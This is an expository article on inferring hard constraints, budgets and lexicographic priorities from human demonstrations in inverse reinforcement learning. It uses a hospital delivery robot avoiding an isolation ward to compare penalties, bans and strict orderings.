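# Inferring hard constraints and lexicographic priorities from demonstrations

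## Rewards, demonstrations, hard constraints and strict priorities

In learning from demonstrations, a machine learning system works out how to do a task by watching someone do it. Researchers usually assume that the person weighs several aims against one another, and design the system to infer the weights. That assumption fits badly when people follow rules that they will not trade off against other aims, such as never entering a certain area or putting safety strictly before speed. Researchers are therefore increasingly trying to infer the rules themselves.

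A hospital wants a delivery robot to copy its human porters. Three routes lead from the pharmacy to the operating theatres: through an isolation ward (4 minutes), round the building (10 minutes) and across a courtyard (12 minutes). The porters never enter the ward. They usually go round the building and occasionally cross the courtyard. What should the robot infer from these choices?

### Rewards, features and weights

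The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. For the robot, the states are places in the hospital, the actions are the turns it can take, and the reward might be minus one for each minute of the trip. A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. A demonstration is one recorded trip, or trajectory, which is the sequence of states visited and actions taken. The agent maximises the expected total reward. Many models discount later rewards, but discounting makes no practical difference on trips this short.

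Rewards are commonly weighted sums. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by a list of features, multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add the results. The hospital example needs only two features, minutes elapsed and ward entries. If each minute subtracts 1 from the reward and each ward entry subtracts p, the three routes have rewards of −4 − p, −10 and −12. The route through the ward is best when p is below 6, and the route around the building is best when p is above 6. Under such a reward, a policy's value depends only on its expected feature totals, so two policies with the same average time and the same average number of ward entries are equally good whatever the weights.

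Abbeel and Ng use highway driving as an example. Their list of things that drivers trade off includes both staying far from pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane. The list is a fair description of what drivers care about, but a weighted sum puts every item on one scale, so enough of a small good can make up for some of a large harm. A driver who has a rule about pedestrians does not weigh their safety against lane position.

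*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The problem has no unique answer. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces IRL with the warning that infinitely many rewards could account for what an expert does. Every IRL method therefore has to add some assumption that narrows the set of possible rewards.

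### The maximum-entropy model of a noisy demonstrator

One assumption has to go at the start, namely that the porters are perfect. If they were minimising time outside the ward without error, a single trip across the courtyard would refute the hypothesis. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced perfect optimisation with a probability for each trajectory:

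P(trajectory) = exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z

In the maximum entropy model, trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. Many distributions over trajectories match the average feature totals in the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, which gives the model its name. This distribution adds no preference among paths beyond what the averages require.

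Z is the sum of exp(reward) over every trajectory the person could have taken. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one, and also makes the probability of each route depend on which other routes were available. If only time matters, at one unit of reward per minute, the model predicts the ward on 99.7% of trips, the way round the building on about 0.25% and the courtyard on 0.03%. If the ward is removed from the sum, Z shrinks to a small fraction of its former size, and the other two routes rise to 88% and 12%, although their rewards are unchanged. Real porters who go round the building on nearly nine trips in ten are therefore behaving much as the model predicts with the ward excluded, whereas their behaviour would be extremely improbable with it included.

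It also matters that the sum runs over whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths, two of which begin with the same turn. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that assigns probability turn by turn gives one half to the path that branches off alone and a quarter to each of the other two, even though the traveller values all three equally.

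The model favours better routes more strongly when the reward is scaled up. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) represents this scale as a separate number, β, that multiplies the reward. When β is zero the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. With the ward struck out, lowering β from 1 to one half changes the split between the two remaining routes from 88 and 12 percent to 73 and 27 percent. The formula is exact only when each action has a certain outcome. For tasks that involve chance, Ziebart and colleagues also multiply by the probabilities of the outcomes, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on how people behave.

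The model has done well on real data. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS traces of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. They assumed that the drivers were trading off time, safety, stress and fuel, which is plausible for taxi routes, but the result doesn't show how well the model would predict a driver who refuses certain roads outright.

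### A ban, a budget and an order of priority

A hospital can keep a robot out of a ward in several ways that sound alike and are not.

A hard constraint bans the ward. Scobee and Sastry define such a constraint as a set of state-action pairs that may not appear in any trajectory. To impose it, they delete the banned actions from every state. If a state has no actions left, they also delete any action that is certain to lead there, so a ban on being in the ward also removes the turn at the ward door. They call the MDP without the ban the nominal model. Under the maximum-entropy model, a banned trajectory has probability zero, and Z sums over the rest. The definition is the same whatever the reason for the ban. In Scobee and Sastry's example of a car, a legal speed limit of 100 km/h and an engine that cannot accelerate faster than 4 m/s² enter the model in the same way. Similarly, a ward that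 the porters may not enter and a ward to which they have no key yield the same constraint set. The difference matters for a robot that has a key, because it could enter the second ward without breaking a rule.

A budget constraint limits the expected total of some cost. If each trip through the ward costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per trip, the robot may go through the ward on 1% of trips. A constrained MDP is an MDP whose reward is to be maximised within such limits. The best policy here uses the whole budget, going through the ward on 1% of trips and round the building on the rest, which reduces the average trip from 10 minutes to 9.94. The robot therefore has to randomise at the first junction, as is typical with budgets. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K budgets some optimal policy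 randomises in no more than K states.

A budget limits only the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a policy with a budget of 25 per episode that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, even though one episode in ten exceeds the mean limit by a factor of four. Likewise, a robot that stays out of the ward for 99 days and goes through it on every trip on the hundredth meets the 1% budget, but an infection-control nurse would not say it had followed the rule.

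The budget becomes a ban only when it is set as low as possible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when the limit equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, which most work sets at zero, and soft when the limit is higher. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero rules out even an occasional ward trip.

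A lexicographic priority ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to choose between options that tie on every higher one, just as the second letter affects the order of two words in a dictionary only if their first letters match. With ward exposure ranked above time, the ward route scores (−1, −4), the way round the building (0, −10) and the courtyard (0, −12). The ward route loses on the first entry, and the way round the building beats the courtyard on the second. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the best policy in the same way. They keep the policies that do best on the first reward, then among those keep the ones that do best on the second, and so on.

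Objectives below the top level therefore affect the choice only when options tie on every level above them. In the hospital, time matters only because two of the routes involve no exposure. If the top objective were a finely graded measure of infection risk, two routes would almost never tie, and the robot would accept an hour's detour for a tiny reduction in risk. Skalse and colleagues allow a tolerance at each level, so policies within a small margin of the best remain under consideration.

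The table compares the three rules with a fixed penalty that counts each ward entry as 20 minutes. It also includes two situations that the porters have not yet faced.

| Rule | Normal day | Building works: the other two routes take 40 minutes each | Other two routes closed, delivery compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 20 minutes per ward entry | Round the building | Through the ward | Through the ward |
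| Hard constraint | Round the building | A 40-minute route | No permitted route exists |
| Budget of 1% | Ward on 1% of trips, otherwise round the building | Ward on 1% of trips, otherwise a 40-minute route | No policy stays within the budget |
| Exposure ranked above time | Round the building | A 40-minute route | Through the ward, by the path with least exposure |

### When a ban is a two-level order

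In the first two situations, the hard constraint and the lexicographic order lead to the same choice because a hard constraint that can be satisfied is equivalent to a lexicographic order with two levels. Here, the top level is ward entries and the second is time. As long as some policy never enters the ward, the best attainable score on the top level is zero, the policies that attain it are exactly those that obey the ban, and the second level picks the fastest of them. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, illustrate this with a path to a target on the far side of an unsafe region. A zero-risk constraint and a lexicographic order both produce a path around the region, while a penalty on risk, or a constraint that tolerates some risk, produces a shorter path through it.

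It matters whether any policy can obey the ban. In the method Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020) present in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, if some policy meets every constraint, the lexicographic solution is also optimal for a cautious version of the constrained problem, which applies each limit from every starting state. If no policy does, the method meets as many constraints as it can in order of importance, and the result generally depends on that order. Teichteil-Königsbuch, in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, considers journeys on which every policy has some chance of ending in a dead end, so a ban on dead ends would rule out every policy. His criterion first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, and only then minimises the average cost of the paths that reach it. Skalse and colleagues count it an advantage of the lexicographic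 approach that the designer need not know beforehand how much safety the environment allows.

Even where the two rules lead to the same route, they carry different information. A ban divides routes into permitted and forbidden without ranking the forbidden ones, while a lexicographic order ranks a route with one minute in the ward above a route with three. A lexicographic order can also have more than two levels, such as exposure first, then noise near sleeping patients, then time. The hospital permits noise but wants as little of it as possible without increasing exposure, and a ban cannot express that preference.

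Positive budgets can also be included in the scheme, though they lose some of their meaning. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa treat every cost below its limit as equal to the limit, so all policies within the budget tie and the primary objective decides among them. But they consider only deterministic policies, which in the hospital example eliminates the 1% of ward trips. Shakerinava and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, a lexicographic problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and works from every starting state, whereas a budget may require randomisation and a policy that depends on the starting state.

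### The same trips from different rules

A robot that has only the porters' records sees only the first column of the table. A finite penalty cannot express a strict rule in general, but with these three routes any penalty above 6 minutes makes going round the building the best choice. Noise in the porters' choices barely helps to distinguish a penalty from a ban. Under the maximum-entropy model, with a penalty of 20 minutes, a porter enters the ward on fewer than one trip in a million and splits the remaining trips 88 to 12 between the other two routes, just as under a ban. At 50 trips a day, the hospital would wait about 75 years for a single ward trip to show that the rule is a penalty. A 1% budget for ward trips is easier to detect, but not from a small sample, because 100 trips in a row would avoid the ward by chance more than a third of the time.

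Scobee and Sastry prefer to explain such behaviour by a simple reward and hard constraints, because that explanation is often shorter, although a short explanation can be wrong. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to groups of demonstrators who share constraints but differ in their preferences. This fits the porters, since one may like the courtyard's fresh air and another may hate the rain, while all of them keep out of the ward.

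The choice of explanation matters when circumstances change. Liu and colleagues describe an expert who always passes up a path worth 10 for one worth 9. Either a ban on a state along the better path or a penalty of slightly more than 1 for entering that state would explain this. If the value of the second path then falls slightly, an agent that has learned the penalty switches to the first path, while an agent that has learned the ban does not. In the hospital, the building works are such a change. If the porters were obeying a rule, a robot that has learned a penalty drives through an isolation ward to save 16 minutes. If they merely disliked the ward, a robot that has learned a ban keeps a surgeon waiting 40 minutes for a delivery that a porter would have made in four.

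## Why no finite weighting expresses a strict rule

A penalty of 20 minutes per ward entry reproduces the porters' trips on a normal day but fails during the building works. A penalty of 50 minutes would work during the building works but fail the first time a detour took an hour. For any finite penalty, a long enough detour makes entering the ward score better than avoiding it. However, a reward need not be a penalty per entry, and another way of scoring trips with a single number might do better.

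Whether a finite weighting can express a strict rule depends on what it has to rank. Guaranteed outcomes, gambles and whole policies each need a separate argument, and the three arguments rest on different assumptions.

### Certain outcomes

Suppose each trip ends with a safety score x and a speed score y, both measured on a continuous scale, and safety has strict priority. The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function u, whatever its shape, can assign a single number to every pair (x, y) so that better pairs always get larger numbers.

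For any safety score x, the outcomes (x, 0) and (x, 1) tie on safety and the second is faster, so u(x, 1) must be larger than u(x, 0), which leaves an interval between the two numbers. If x′ is a higher safety score, even the slow outcome (x′, 0) beats (x, 1), so the interval for x′ lies entirely above the interval for x. Every safety score therefore has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, so picking one from each would assign a different fraction to every safety score. This is impossible because safety scores range over the real numbers, which, unlike the fractions, cannot be listed one after another.

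Shakerinava and colleagues point out that a square has exactly as many points as a line, so there are enough numbers to give each point in the square its own. But no such assignment preserves the lexicographic order.

However, the proof needs a continuum of safety scores, and the porters' rule only counts ward entries. If the robot knows exactly how each trip will turn out, the single number −k − t/(t + 1) ranks every trip correctly, where k is the number of ward entries and t is the time in minutes. Because t/(t + 1) is always less than 1, no delay can outweigh a single entry. This formula is not a weighted sum, since each extra minute counts for less than the one before.

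### Gambles and the missing break-even point

Suppose a 9-minute route uses a lift that occasionally opens into the ward, while a safe route takes 10 minutes. A robot that maximises the average of −k − t/(t + 1) values the saved minute at 1/110, so it takes the lift whenever the ward risk is below about 0.9%. A plain penalty of 1,000 minutes is stricter, but the robot still accepts any ward risk below 0.1% to save one minute. A penalty of a million minutes lowers that threshold to one in a million, whereas a strict rule would allow no risk at all.

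John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over gambles an average of a single number can represent. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out their four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
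- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then for some probability p the person is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

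Preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function ranks every gamble by its average utility. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Strict rules violate continuity, which requires that if A is preferred to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a 9-minute trip outside the ward, B a 10-minute trip outside the ward, and C a trip through it, and consider a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If the rule is never to risk entering the ward, the gamble is better than B when p is 1 and worse than B when p is anything less, so no value of p makes the two equally good.

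In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved what form preferences take without the continuity axiom. In the version that Shakerinava and colleagues give, preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still have a utility function, but its values are lists of numbers. To compare gambles, one averages each entry over a gamble's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and then compares the resulting lists lexicographically. So if preferences satisfy those three axioms but no single-number utility function represents them, they must have a lexicographic form.

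A ranking determines these lists less tightly than it determines ordinary utilities. Adding any multiple of a higher entry to a lower one leaves the ranking unchanged, because the lower entry counts only when the higher ones tie. The hospital could score time as minutes, or as minutes plus five for each ward entry, and the two scores would rank every gamble identically as long as ward entries come first. A learner that recovered the porters' whole ranking still could not tell which score they had in mind.

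Hausner's theorem also leaves open how many entries the lists need. Shakerinava and colleagues settle this for a common case with an axiom they call Safety First. It singles out one outcome as a disaster and requires, for every ε above zero and all safe gambles p and q, that

ε · disaster + (1 − ε) · p ≺ q

where ≺ means "is worse than". Here p may be the best safe gamble there is and q the worst. If continuity still holds among the safe gambles, and the other three axioms hold throughout, two entries are enough. A safe outcome scores (0, its utility) and the disaster scores (−1, 0). The average of the first entry is then minus the probability of disaster, and utility decides between gambles that are equally safe. A 9-minute trip with a one-in-10,000 chance of the ward scores about (−0.0001, −9). It loses to a safe trip of 10 minutes, at (0, −10), and to a safe trip of ten hours, at (0, −600).

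The axiom makes all disasters equally bad. A minute in the ward and an hour there both score −1, so the model is better suited to a rule against entering the ward than to one about total exposure.

For tasks with many steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add the assumption that past events do not affect preferences about future ones, which gives a lexicographic MDP, where each step yields a list of rewards. In the two-entry version, a disaster ends the task, and each reward counts in proportion to the chance that the rest of the task stays safe. The agent must track both numbers. In their four-step example, it gives up a high reward on one side of the map because the other side is safer, but it takes the high reward where both directions are equally safe. Their proof that some deterministic policy is always best assumes discounting on every objective, but the two-entry version does not discount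 the chance of disaster. For tasks with a fixed maximum length, working backwards from the last step still gives a deterministic policy.

### Whole policies

The theorems about gambles cover every conceivable gamble, but a hospital offers only a few, so a scalar reward might still correctly rank everything the robot could actually do. Theorem 1 of *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) largely removes this possibility. It applies to an MDP with several reward functions and a criterion that ranks policies by their expected totals on each. If any single reward function, in the same environment and with the same discounting, ranks all the policies as the criterion does, then so does some weighted sum of the original reward functions. Ruling out every set of weights therefore rules out every scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action.

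The proof uses the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for its state-action pair, so it is a linear function of the counts. Two policies that tie on all the original objectives must also tie on the single reward, because the ranking depends only on those objectives. A linear function that is constant wherever several others are constant is a weighted sum of those others. Policies can produce only some combinations of counts, but these fill a region with room to move in every direction, which is enough to extend the argument to the whole space. Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, in which a society that is indifferent whenever all its members are must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

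No finite weight produces strict priority, as we can see by plotting each policy as a point, with ward entries per trip on the horizontal axis and average minutes on the vertical. If each entry has a weight of p minutes, tied policies lie on a straight line, because saving p minutes makes up for one more entry. Raising the weight makes these lines steeper, but they become vertical only when time doesn't count at all, and then going round the building is no better than crossing the courtyard. A lexicographic order has no such lines, since two different points never tie.

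The sloping lines produce wrong rankings even where the penalty gives the right best policy, as 20 minutes does on a normal day. With that penalty included, a policy that uses the ward on one trip in ten and otherwise goes round the building averages 11.4 minutes a trip, so it ranks above always crossing the courtyard, which takes 12. The porters would reject that ranking. Even with a penalty of 1,000 minutes, such a policy still ranks above the courtyard if it uses the ward on fewer than about 0.2% of trips.

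For lexicographic objectives, Skalse and Abate conclude that no scalar reward gives the right ranking if two of the objectives each distinguish between at least some policies and rank the policies in neither the same order nor exactly opposite orders. They prove a similar result for a constrained objective, which ranks policies that miss a limit by how close they come to it, and ranks the rest by the main reward. This result does not apply if the two rewards agree, or if the limit is at or beyond one end of the attainable range. A total ban sets the limit exactly at the end of the range, so the result does not cover it, but the courtyard argument does. A ban has to rank every policy that sometimes uses the ward below one that always crosses the courtyard, and no finite penalty can produce that ranking while still favouring the way round the building.

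### Budgets break a second axiom

Budgets are harder to express with a scalar reward than strict priorities are. Under the hospital's 1% budget, the robot should use the ward occasionally, but it always uses the ward if the penalty for doing so is below the break-even value of 6 minutes, and never does if the penalty is above it. At exactly 6 minutes, a 1% share scores the same as any other.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a small example with the same difficulty. An agent must maximize a main reward while keeping the average of a second reward from falling below zero. It starts on the left or the right, and only the first step counts. Starting on the right earns 1 on both rewards. From the left, staying earns 0 on both, while moving right earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. If the agent starts on the left 75% of the time, the best it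 can do is stay there with probability 2/3 and otherwise move. If it starts there 60% of the time, it should stay with probability 1/3. Starts on the right raise the second reward's average, which allows some moves from the left, so the best policy is random and depends on how often each start occurs.

Adding the two rewards with the weight at which the limit just binds does not guarantee that the optimal policy respects the limit. Szepesvári calls the assumption that it does the scalarization fallacy. In his example, the weight is 1, which makes moving and staying on the left equally good, so every policy is optimal for the combined reward, including those that break the limit. A learning algorithm can still find the right mixture if it keeps adjusting the weight quickly and the policy slowly. In a simulation with the two speeds reversed, the policy kept swinging between its extremes.

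Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the axioms. Constrained MDPs can violate continuity, as strict priorities do, but they can also violate independence. The hospital's 1% budget is an example. The hospital prefers going round the building every time, which meets the budget, to using the ward on 2% of trips, which does not. Mixing each policy half and half with going round the building leaves the first unchanged, at 10 minutes a trip, but reduces the second's use of the ward to 1% of trips. The second policy now meets the budget and is faster, at 9.94 minutes, so the preference reverses. Lexicographic preferences never reverse in this way, and Shakerinava and colleagues give this as the reason lexicographic MDPs keep the well-behaved optimal policies of ordinary MDPs.

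### The reward hypothesis

These results are part of a dispute about what reward can express. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling and colleagues found that the goals that fit this hypothesis are exactly those that satisfy the four axioms and a fifth about time. The fifth axiom requires that putting the same step in front of two possible histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which becomes the discount for that step.

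The fifth axiom is needed because the reward can depend only on the most recent step. If the reward could depend on the whole history, the first four axioms would be enough, since each step could be rewarded by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. A reward that depends on history can therefore express some goals that Skalse and Abate show an ordinary reward function cannot, such as aversion to risk in the total reward. It still cannot express strict priority, which violates continuity, because without continuity there is no single utility whose increases could serve as rewards.

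The best-known exchange on this subject also concerns a broader claim about intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel must perceive, plan and remember where it buried its nuts just to keep its hunger down. The paper also says that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and it treats multi-objective learning as a formulation for special cases that a general solution would cover.

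Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reverse that last argument. A scalar is a list of one number, so learning from a scalar reward is a special case of learning from lists of rewards. They argue that weighted sums restrict what an agent can do in two ways. The first is that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. This is true on continuous scales, but the formula for whole ward entries shows that it is not true for every set of deterministic outcomes. The second is that some sensible compromises are not optimal for any weights. Suppose a corridor beside the ward takes 8 minutes and counts as half an entry. It beats the ward only if the penalty per entry is above 8 minutes, and beats the way round the building only if the penalty is below 4, so no penalty selects it. A hospital that allowed at most half an entry on any one trip would choose the corridor.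 If the limit applied only to the average, the robot could do better by alternating between the ward and the way round the building, which also averages half an entry but takes 7 minutes on average. This second restriction therefore matters most where policies have to be deterministic.

Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger argument in denying that scalar reward is the general case, and Skalse and Abate's theorem has since supported it. But a list of rewards makes a rule strict only if someone specifies, or a learner infers, that the first entry has priority. The theorem also does not refute Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, which they distinguish from Sutton's in a footnote. Their hypothesis requires only that abilities arise from pursuing some reward, which could be true even if many goals have no scalar form. Vamplew and colleagues accept it for knowledge, learning and imitation, but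 they also object on safety grounds. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that develops wide-ranging abilities, including persuading people to help it, from a reward for collecting round pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues liken this to the thought experiment of a machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

### Any one policy can be made optimal

The best reply to the impossibility results is that nobody needs the whole ranking. Take any policy that picks one definite action in each state. Give a reward of 0 for each action it picks and −1 for every other action, and the policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate include this construction in their own paper, and Silver and colleagues likewise accept that a suitably chosen reward can induce any behaviour. If the hospital's map never changes, a scalar reward can keep the robot out of the ward for good. (The construction is less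 help with a budget, because no scalar reward makes a randomised policy the only optimal one.)

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows the limits of this reply. In its setup, one person has a task in mind and gives a learner a reward to maximise. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, there are tasks that no reward captures. One is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Any reward that makes "always north" and "always east" equally good also makes it good to switch between them. But for any finite environment, an efficient algorithm can find a reward that captures the task or establish that there is none.

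They tried the algorithm on a small grid containing a goal and a fire, where moves slip sideways 35% of the time. The two policies they labelled acceptable are extremely cautious. Beside the fire, both choose a move that cannot end in it and rely on a slip to carry the agent onwards. A standard learner trained on the reward the algorithm found quickly learned one of these policies. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour. So a scalar reward can teach very strict caution, provided the designer already knows the map and which policies are acceptable.

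Skalse and Abate answer that the learner rarely finds the best policy in complex tasks, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. With the 20-minute penalty, a robot that was making one ward trip in ten when its training stopped would rank above a robot that always crossed the courtyard.

Changing environments are a more serious problem for the reply. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward suiting them all. In the hospital, some penalty works for every map on which the detours have a known maximum length, but no penalty works for every possible map. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But inverse reinforcement learning is attractive largely because a learned reward can be reused in new situations, where the reply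 offers no guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that most reward-learning methods fit a scalar reward of exactly this kind, so their model of a demonstrator with strict priorities is wrong from the start.

### Should a minute risk override everything else?

Giving up continuity would mean that time hardly ever affects the choice of route, because two routes almost never tie on a finely graded risk of infection. A difference in risk of one in a billion would outweigh any delay, and the choice would usually depend on differences far smaller than the errors in the hospital's risk estimates.

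The porters' rule can be defended as a ban on actions under the porter's control, since a porter either turns in at the ward door or doesn't, and many routes tie at not turning in. That defence does not extend to strict priority for a probability, which Safety First requires. Moving delays into the top level, on the grounds that late deliveries also harm patients, does not save strict priority, because risks from delay and infection would then have to be traded off within that level at some exchange rate. Shakerinava and colleagues restrict lexicographic objectives to cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, and accept that these may be less common in practice. A tolerance at each level softens the priority, as does ignoring differences below a significance threshold.

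The objection succeeds against strict priority taken literally, and it makes large finite weights look better than the theorems suggest. Suppose the robot weighs one ward entry the same as a million minutes of delay. It would accept a one-in-two-million chance of entering the ward to save a minute, which few hospitals would mind. It would knowingly drive through the ward only to save nearly two years, far longer than any delivery takes. With ordinary delays, this behavior is hard to distinguish from a strict rule applied with common sense. But a designer who chooses such a weight already knows that the rule is strict and roughly how long the delays can be. A learner has to infer the weight from the porters' trips, and if the porters never enter the ward, their trips don't show how long a delay would make them do so.

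## Fitting a weighted reward to someone who never breaks a rule

Any penalty above 6 minutes per ward entry reproduces the porters' usual route round the building. In a second building, a route through another isolation ward might also take 4 minutes, but the only detour might take 60. Porters who obey the rule would take the detour, and a robot would do the same only if the penalty were above 56 minutes. The first building's records show that the penalty is above 6 minutes, but not that it has to be above 56.

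### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out when a penalty for failure does the job of a ban. They separate the states from which an agent can still avoid failure for ever from those in which failure has become inevitable, such as the position of a robot that has just driven off a ledge. They assume that rewards are bounded, that each action has a certain outcome, and that once failure is inevitable it happens within some maximum number of steps, T. Under these conditions there is a finite threshold p\* such that, for every penalty above it, all optimal policies avoid failure whenever they can. These policies also earn as much as the best policy under a hard constraint. For tasks that proceed in steps, a sufficient threshold is

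p\* = [G + (a − b)/γ − V] / γ^T

Here γ is the discount factor, G is an upper limit on the reward the agent can collect once failure is inevitable, and V is the value of the worst position from which it can stay safe. The middle term compares a, the best immediate reward for a step that makes failure inevitable, with b, the worst immediate reward for a step that keeps the agent safe.

The threshold rises when there is more to gain from failing or when the safe alternatives are poor. It also grows exponentially with T, because the agent discounts the delayed penalty. In one example, a robot loses reward while it is on a shelf and gains reward while it falls off. With Massiani and colleagues' settings, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, and about 295 if it lasts five.

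The choice of reward matters just as much. For a simulated satellite that earns a reward only for reaching its target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. When Massiani and colleagues instead rewarded the satellite for being near that orbit at any speed, the required penalty was 111, although the reward never exceeded 1 per step. With a reward function that gave less reward for high speed and thrust, the required penalty was 136.

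Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty, though harmless in theory, can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned. A neural network that has to fit values ranging from −10 to −1,000,000 can easily fail to capture the 2-minute difference between the hospital's two permitted routes. The researchers therefore advise using the smallest penalty that suffices, but concede that designers often cannot compute it. Their proof does not cover policies represented by neural networks, but they cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods did better than algorithms designed for constraints.

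The guarantee applies only to a total ban. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that when experts share a budget but have different rewards, there may be no single penalty that explains them all. Suppose porters use the ward on 1% of both routine and urgent trips, and each minute counts double on urgent ones. A penalty makes that mixture optimal only at the break-even point, which is 6 for routine trips and 12 for urgent ones, so no single penalty fits both. Under a ban, any penalty above 12 would work for both.

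There is therefore a good case for using penalties to represent a ban if someone knows the map and the rewards. The threshold depends on V, the value of the worst safe position, and V differs between the hospital's two buildings.

### Why the fitted weight never settles

To see what maximum-entropy IRL learns from the first building, leave out the courtyard, so that each trip goes either through the ward or round the building. Let w be the penalty per ward entry, in minutes. The model then gives the way round the building a probability of 1/(1 + exp(6 − w)). If all N demonstrations go that way, the log-likelihood is

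N log(1 / (1 + exp(6 − w)))

When w is 6, the model predicts that half of all trips go through the ward, and at 10 it predicts 1.8%. Since the porters never go through the ward, every increase in w improves the fit a little. The log-likelihood rises towards zero without reaching it, so no finite value of w is best.

The model is meant to match the porters' feature averages, but it cannot do this either. The porters average exactly zero ward entries per trip, and the model's average is above zero for any finite w.

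Statisticians call this situation separation. With w as its only unknown, the model is a logistic regression, the standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't. Separation occurs when some combination of the inputs perfectly divides the cases where the outcome happened from those where it didn't. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) credits Albert and Anderson with proving in 1984 that separation is necessary and sufficient for a maximum-likelihood estimate to have an infinite component. In its example, a model of basketball teams' abilities, the estimate for the Philadelphia 76ers is infinite and therefore missing from the plot. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) describes separation as surprisingly common in applied work, especially with yes-or-no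 predictors, and whether a route enters the ward is such a predictor.

A computer will still return a finite penalty, but its size depends partly on when the fitting stops. Gradient ascent on the average log-likelihood, starting from zero with a step size of 1, gives a penalty of about 12.9 after 1,000 steps and 15.2 after 10,000. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* warns that estimates from separated data can vary considerably between software programs, because the programs use different stopping rules.

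### The prior supplies the number

The usual remedy is a prior, which makes very large weights less plausible before any data arrive. A Gaussian prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 3.2 minutes subtracts 0.05w² from the log-likelihood. The best w is then the point at which the gain from a slightly better fit equals the cost of a slightly larger weight:

N / (1 + exp(w − 6)) = 0.1w

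The solution is about 9.0 after 20 demonstrations and 13.3 after 2,000. The difference comes only from the number of records, since the porters' rule and behaviour are the same in both cases.

In this equation, the number of demonstrations and the strength of the prior matter only through their ratio, so making the prior a hundred times weaker has the same effect as collecting a hundred times as many trips. The table also includes the Jeffreys prior, a common remedy in logistic regression which, as *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* notes, always gives finite estimates. In the hospital, it amounts to adding to the records half a trip through the ward and half a trip round the building, which gives w = 6 + log(2N + 1).

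| Prior on the ward penalty | Estimate after 20 trips | Estimate after 2,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | No finite estimate | No finite estimate |
| Gaussian, subtracting 0.05w² | 9.0 | 13.3 |
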